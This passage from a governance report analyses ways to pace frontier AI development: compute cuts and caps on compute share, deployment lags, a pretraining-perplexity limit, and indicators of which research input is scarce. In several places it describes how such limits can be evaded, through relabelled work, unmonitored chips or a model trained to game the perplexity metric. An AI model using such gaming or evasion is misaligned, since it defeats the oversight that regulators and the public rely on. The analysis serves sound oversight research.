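Here f is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β measures how quickly software gets harder to improve. A company with a tenth of the training compute needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to improve further. If software doesn't get harder to improve (β = 0), the slowdown N equals f. If it gets harder very quickly, N approaches 10. For example, if f = 4 and β = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

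Under the minimum rule with compute as the bottleneck, f is 10, so N is also 10 for any β. The interval from 3.5 to 8 lies entirely below 10, but this is not evidence against the minimum rule, because the model assumes, largely based on a poll of AI researchers, that research effort falls less than compute does. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the current pace of software progress.

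Greenblatt's automated case and the AI Futures analysis both imply an exponent of about 0.78, since 5^0.78 is 3.5 and 10^0.78 is 6. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because one estimate covers algorithmic progress and the other covers capability. Still, both suggest that a large cut to a mostly automated company would have over half the effect that the minimum rule predicts. The estimate of 6 for a tenfold cut may be too low, because it assumes one continuous training run, but companies sometimes have to start from scratch with a new design. The estimate falls to about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI systems can do all of a company's coding.

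Stopping growth in compute is milder than cutting compute, and its effect depends heavily on timing. In one run of the AI Futures Model, stopping the growth of experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 delays fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delays that milestone by only about a year, to March 2031. A freeze slows progress only as the missing growth adds up, so a late freeze has little time to delay the milestone. In the same run, however, the 2029 freeze still lengthens the later step to superintelligence from about 1.3 years to four.

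### Limits on compute

In mid-2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction.

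Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research and development. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

Their illustrative company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities work, so a 15% cap would be a 4.3-fold cut. With the exponent of 0.78 implied above, that makes progress about three times slower at first. But the cap limits only the share of compute, and the total keeps growing. If the company's compute triples every year, as chips at AI companies roughly have, its capabilities teams would be back to their original amount after 16 months. From then on, their compute would stay 16 months behind where it would have been without the cap.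 A delay of about a year is therefore plausible, but a longer one would need a cap that tightens over time or a limit on total compute.

The cap's main strength is that it covers experiments, AI researchers and training runs together, so a company can't escape it by moving chips from one use to another. A company can still get around it by finding methods that use less compute or by describing capabilities work as something else. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on research inputs needs this, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors.

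One such limit is a deployment lag, which allows companies to do AI research only with models that are at least, say, six months old. A lag restricts the quality of research labour, whereas a cap restricts compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as equal to or slightly better than lags, but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits.

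The two models of limitation give another reason to combine a cap with a lag. If experiment compute were the single bottleneck, a lag would add little to a cap, except where newer models choose better experiments. If labour and compute limit research together, the cap and the lag each slow it separately. If AI labour can replace experiments, a cap without a lag becomes less effective with every new model.

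### A limit on perplexity

A different approach is to limit what training produces. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in unseen text, so lower is better. Companies measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. *OpenAI proposes "common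 limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. Companies would commit not to cross a first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass an agreed test.

This closes one way around a compute cap. A company that invents a better pretraining method gets a lower loss from the same chips, so it reaches the limit sooner. The limit therefore covers compute, data and algorithms together, but only to the extent that they improve pretraining.

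Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight and calls loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan predicts that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

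In this report's terms, Kaplan predicts that developers would substitute reinforcement learning for pretraining, and there is evidence that they can. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training (everything after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models.

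That history is close to an experiment that adds only one input, and it shows that better post-training helps without better pretraining. It doesn't show how long the gains would last. They came while reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and OpenAI has improved its pretraining again since GPT-5.3, which would make sense if post-training alone had begun to yield less. The measurements are also imperfect, since OpenAI admits that it used little test data, and a change in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. A company could learn more by applying both old and new reinforcement learning to both old and new pretrained models.

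In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any person. That AI could then find ways to build still more capable systems despite a limit on pretraining perplexity. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard to which companies could add other limits. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses, so neither company disputes the problem. The proposal also calls for "perplexity and other measurements".

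Comparing companies is an easier problem to solve. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and models split text into tokens differently. If one model reads a passage as 100 tokens with a loss of 0.80 each, and another reads it as 125 tokens with a loss of 0.64 each, both have a total loss of 80 and predict the passage equally well. But the second appears much closer to a limit based on loss per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit first. Measuring loss per character on a shared test set would remove most of this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble the test set fairly easily.

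Deliberate gaming is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one or struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective is a trick.

A limit on training also lets unused improvements pile up. Suppose companies stay at the same perplexity for a year while their algorithms become three times as efficient and their chips triple. The first training run after the limit ends could use nine times as much effective compute, which would return capability to its old path in a single jump. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and argue that it makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They add that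 other restrictions have the same problem, since a company under a compute cap could move its chips back to research when the cap ended. They would much prefer a perplexity limit that also slowed research into better pretraining algorithms.

### The case against slowing down

Slower AI progress delays the benefits of AI along with its risks, and the companies and countries that agree to slow down may fall behind those that don't. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a complete pause a blunder because AI progress might resume later in worse circumstances. Leicht is more open to moderating the pace but considers many of the available mechanisms flawed, and warns that policymakers will hastily adopt a flawed one if nobody has prepared a better one.

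For the United States, much of the argument is about China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US can slow down and still stay ahead, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. Parrack considers three ways this could fail: China might pool its compute when American companies can't, export controls might break down, or the US might lose its lead by accident. Lifland and colleagues add that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal.

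The size of the cut determines how much of the American advantage remains. If Chinese companies use the same share of their compute for research as American companies did before the cut, and don't slow down, a tenfold American cut would leave the US with slightly less research compute than China. Cutting the American share from 64% to 15% would leave the US with about twice as much. But that compute is spread over several companies, so if China pooled its chips, the largest American company could still fall behind. The nine-to-one ratio also matters less if compute isn't the main limit on Chinese research. Parrack's argument is therefore strongest for moderate cuts, and it depends on compute limiting research in both countries.

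Capping the wrong input has drawbacks. If the input is in surplus, companies pay to comply but nobody gains any time, and the public may believe that the risk is under control. If the input has good substitutes, the cap can steer research towards methods that are harder to oversee, which is Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning. A strict limit on chips would also reward anyone who got the same results with fewer. Those methods would remain after the limit ended and would help every group with few chips, including those that never agreed to slow down. A limit on all research compute could also hold back safety research, which is why Larsen and Dean cap only the compute used for capabilities research.

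These drawbacks favour limits that cover several inputs and can change when the evidence changes. They also count against choosing an input just because it is easy to measure. They are not a decisive argument against slowing down, since even a partial slowdown provides time.

### Watching for a change in the limiting input

A limit on one input can work one year and fail the next if a different input has become scarce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their research and of the effects. Several can also show which input is becoming scarce. The table adds experiment queues, which the paper doesn't list as a separate measure.

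| What to track | Sign that compute is getting scarcer | Sign that labour or checking is getting scarcer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of spending | Experiments take a growing share | Staff and AI researchers take a growing share | If inputs are substitutes, a growing share can mean that the input got cheaper |
| Experiment queues | Ideas wait longer for chips | Chips stand idle, or results wait longer for review | Managers can shorten a queue by rejecting more proposals |
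| Researchers' time | More time goes into saving compute | More time goes into reviewing AI output | Priorities change for other reasons, and software can't track thinking |
| Efficiency at several scales | New methods help only in large training runs | Gains slow down at every scale | Better data can look like better algorithms |

Chan and colleagues would track compute spending as a share of all research spending, because a rising share could signal automation. To find the limiting input, a company has to separate the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute that runs experiments. Suppose a company spends 60% of its budget on experiments and training and 40% on staff, and later spends 45% on experiments and training, 35% on running AI researchers and 20% on staff. The share spent on research labour, by people and AI systems together, has risen from 40% to 55%. Compute's total share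 has also risen, from 60% to 80%, which could wrongly suggest a growing dependence on chips for experiments.

The number of researchers is just as easy to misread. Automation could let a company manage with fewer people, but Chan and colleagues expect staff numbers to hold steady or grow while some essential work still depends on people. A growing staff may therefore mean that human labour has become the bottleneck, not that automation has stalled.

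Data on how researchers spend their time would show more directly what limits AI progress. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, for example as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. If AI systems took over the coding and reviewing grew from a tenth to half of the working week, further limits on coding agents would probably do little to slow progress, because reviewing would already be the bottleneck. The software would need strict privacy rules, and it would miss thinking done away from the screen.

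Measuring algorithmic efficiency at several scales can show how long a limit on training compute will remain effective. Suppose the limit is a tenth of what today's largest runs use. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, companies will reach today's capability under the limit in about two years. If it rises only 1.3-fold a year in smaller runs, the slow pace Gundlach and colleagues found in very small ones, they will need almost nine years. Measuring efficiency only in large runs could therefore lead people to greatly underestimate how long the limit will remain effective.

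Companies already hold most of this information, but publishing some of it would reveal their plans to competitors. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals for compute use and spending shares. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research that AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data.

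None of these indicators measures an elasticity, so a company could report all of them and its limiting input could still be unclear. A factorial test inside the company would settle more. A simpler option would be to raise or cut compute by 10% each quarter for a few randomly chosen teams. If cuts began to hurt much more than increases helped, compute would be near the level where a cap has the most effect. If neither made any difference, regulators would know that the company had more compute than it needed and that their cap was restricting the surplus.
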